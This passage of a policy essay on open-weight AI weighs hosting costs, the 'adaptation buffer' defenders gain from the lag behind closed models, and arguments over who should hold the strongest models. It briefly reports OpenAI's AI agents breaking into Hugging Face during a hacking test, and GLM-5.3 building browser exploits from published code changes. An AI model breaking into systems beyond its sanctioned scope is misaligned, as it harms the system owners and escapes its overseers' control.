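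Few individuals would buy the server for Large 4, but a university, a large newsroom or a mid-sized company could. Others could rent one. At an assumed $4 per GPU per hour, eight GPUs cost $32 an hour, or $96 for the tenant's three-hour evening session. If fifty members of her association shared the server, each would pay about $2. If the rental company cut them off, they could run the same model on a competitor's servers, which users of Fable could not do.

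Most people will instead use an open model that someone else hosts. This can be cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long hacking runs cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, though Opus got further. But users who pay DeepSeek to host the model send it their questions, so they lose the privacy that Gladstein values. Mistral requires anyone who offers Large 4 as a service to get a separate commercial licence, which could limit competition between hosts.

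Publishing weights makes the quality of AI people can use more equal, but not the quantity, since a property company can buy a hundred servers and run the same model on all of them.

### How long defenders have

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some warning. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this lag an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner points out that although building the most advanced AI gets more expensive every year, the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid, falls rapidly.

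This is why she considers it futile to try to permanently stop a dangerous ability from spreading. She compares it to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls track a scarce material, and even they have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

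*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and also blocks good uses. It calls for more effort to reduce the harm a given AI capability does once it has spread.

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model in month 0. Open models match it in month 4 or month 7, the ends of AISI's range. Defenders start at once, and each defence takes a certain time to put in place. (The preparation times in the table are invented.)

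| Defence | Months needed | Open model in month 4 | In month 7 | In month 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second login check at a small firm | 1 | Ready | Ready | Ready |
| Fix flaws in a browser that updates itself | 3 | Ready | Ready | Ready |
| Check and repair 200 clinics' booking pages | 6 | Late | Ready | Ready |
| Stockpile masks for a country | 12 | Late | Late | Ready |
| Make every DNA supplier screen its orders | 18 | Late | Late | Late |
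| Replace a hospital's outdated devices | 36 | Late | Late | Late |

The last column adds six months to the longer lag. Toner suggests that developers can gain such time by delaying open releases of the most dangerous abilities for a while, or that researchers can forecast an ability before it appears, so that defenders start earlier. Six months gained either way would be enough to get the masks ready, but not the hospital, because work on it has to begin long before anyone knows exactly what the threat will be.

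A late defence is still worth having, because the open model will remain available indefinitely. If the model is released in month 7 and the masks arrive in month 12, the country is unprotected for five months, but it would be unprotected for much longer if it gave up on the masks.

Events in biology suggest that the slower defences arrive late. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra safeguards against biological misuse. By April 2026, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 on Epoch AI's index, well above Opus 4's 143. Reports of new US rules on DNA orders came only in November 2026, about 18 months after Opus 4. The index measures general ability, so Kimi K2.6 may have been worse than Opus 4 at biology. But if the index is a fair guide, the buffer had ended before the new rules arrived.

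Even the quick defences can have gaps. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before users receive them in an update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used such changes to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim. Mozilla had already found and fixed the flaws, so to prevent such attacks it would have had to send out its updates sooner or publish the changes later, not search better for flaws.

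Toner also warns that somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no buffer. She doesn't claim that her approach will always prevent a catastrophe, and she is pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years. She still prefers it to permanent restrictions, which she expects would damage freedom and become less effective as the ability got cheaper. She also sees some reason for optimism because local governments, companies and individuals can do a lot without an international agreement.

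### Who should have the strongest models

Supporters of open release argue that keeping weights closed gives too much power to the few companies able to build AI. Solaiman notes that those companies also decide whose values the models reflect and who gets access. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* adds that smaller countries can't rely on a foreign supplier if another government can cut off their access. The events of June 2026 strengthen this argument.

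Open models can also help defenders directly. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. This is true for organisations able to install such a system, but Hugging Face is unusually well qualified to do so.

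Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, also worries about concentrated power but doesn't ask for every model to be open. In his essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he opposes reserving advanced AI for "the blessed few". He fears that a small group with much better models could dominate everyone else, and that courts and legislatures will fall behind a government that uses AI. He therefore wants the press, ordinary citizens and the bodies that oversee government to have strong models, and wants any restrictions to address specific, measurable risks.

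Barak expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, partly because agents could do tedious work that a hospital can't afford now, such as updating and monitoring its systems. He is less sure about biology, where he sees refusals as a way to delay misuse until defences improve. Cheap hosted models could meet most of his aims while letting the host keep its filters. But the host could also cut off a newspaper's access if the paper displeased the government, so that access would need legal protection.

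Meta has made a version of this case that centers on individuals. In 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted everyone to have a "personal superintelligence" that would help them pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with plans to automate all valuable work centrally. This is close to the aim of differential empowerment. However, a company can still control a personal assistant, and Zuckerberg also said Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. An assistant that knew a person's goals and ran on Meta's servers could be very useful to Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising.

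Meta's open models also served its business. According to Hindustan Times, they undercut rivals that sell AI and didn't reduce Meta's advertising income. By July 2026, Meta had stepped back from its earlier support for openness, according to Dawn, but that month it joined Microsoft, Nvidia and others in signing a letter against new restrictions on open models. The signatories argued that open models help small companies compete and let outsiders find flaws, according to The News' *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, because it sells more chips if many organisations run their own.

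Companies on the other side have interests too. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive opposes a ban but prefers chip controls and mandatory safety tests, which would favour companies that already have a lot of computing power. OpenAI signed later, although The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that both companies were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models. These interests don't prove the companies' claims about risk false, but they are a reason to check the claims against independent tests.

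One argument for withholding the most dangerous abilities is that some defenders adapt slowly. Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety non-profit SaferAI, considers Delangue's claim overstated. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. A developer can also publish later what it withholds now, but it can't take back what it has published. For an ability that could kill millions, this irreversibility seems a better argument than any estimate of how many attackers there are, since nobody knows.

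The argument against releasing weights is much weaker for abilities that do only moderate harm, or that attackers can already get elsewhere. It also depends on nearly every capable developer cooperating. The White House reportedly prefers bans on particular Chinese models to a general ban. But criminals can ignore such a ban, so banning a model that is already circulating could hurt defenders, such as law-abiding small businesses, more than attackers. An agreement before release would work better and may be possible. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models like Mythos are dangerous, China won't want them to be open either.

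### Public models and computing

Governments could also fund AI that doesn't depend on the business plans of Meta or DeepSeek. Switzerland has an open model called Apertus, which heise's *Mistral 3* attributes to researchers from ETH Zurich and elsewhere. They trained it on a public supercomputer, and its largest version has 70 billion parameters. More than 1,000 researchers in the BigScience project, working in over 30 groups, built and documented an earlier model, BLOOM. Solaiman counts BLOOM among the fully open systems, whose training data outsiders can also examine. Access to this data makes it easier to find out why a model recommends one political party too often.

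Public developers will struggle to keep up with the best private ones. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 alone, yet according to its own model card, Chinese open models still score higher than its Large 4 model. Governments may get better value from adapting existing open models to local law and small languages than from training a rival from scratch.

Paying for computers would help people who can't afford to run the free weights themselves. At the assumed rent of $32 an hour, $10 million would keep about 36 eight-GPU servers running for a year. Legal aid offices, local newspapers and small clinics could share them, and the operator could still block dangerous requests and ban people who misuse the service. A university or an independent public body would be a better operator than a ministry, which might be tempted to read a newspaper's questions about itself. The operator's funding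 should last several years at a time, so that a government can't punish users by cutting the next budget. None of this would help Gladstein's dissident, who can't trust any server that her government controls and will still need a model small enough for her laptop.
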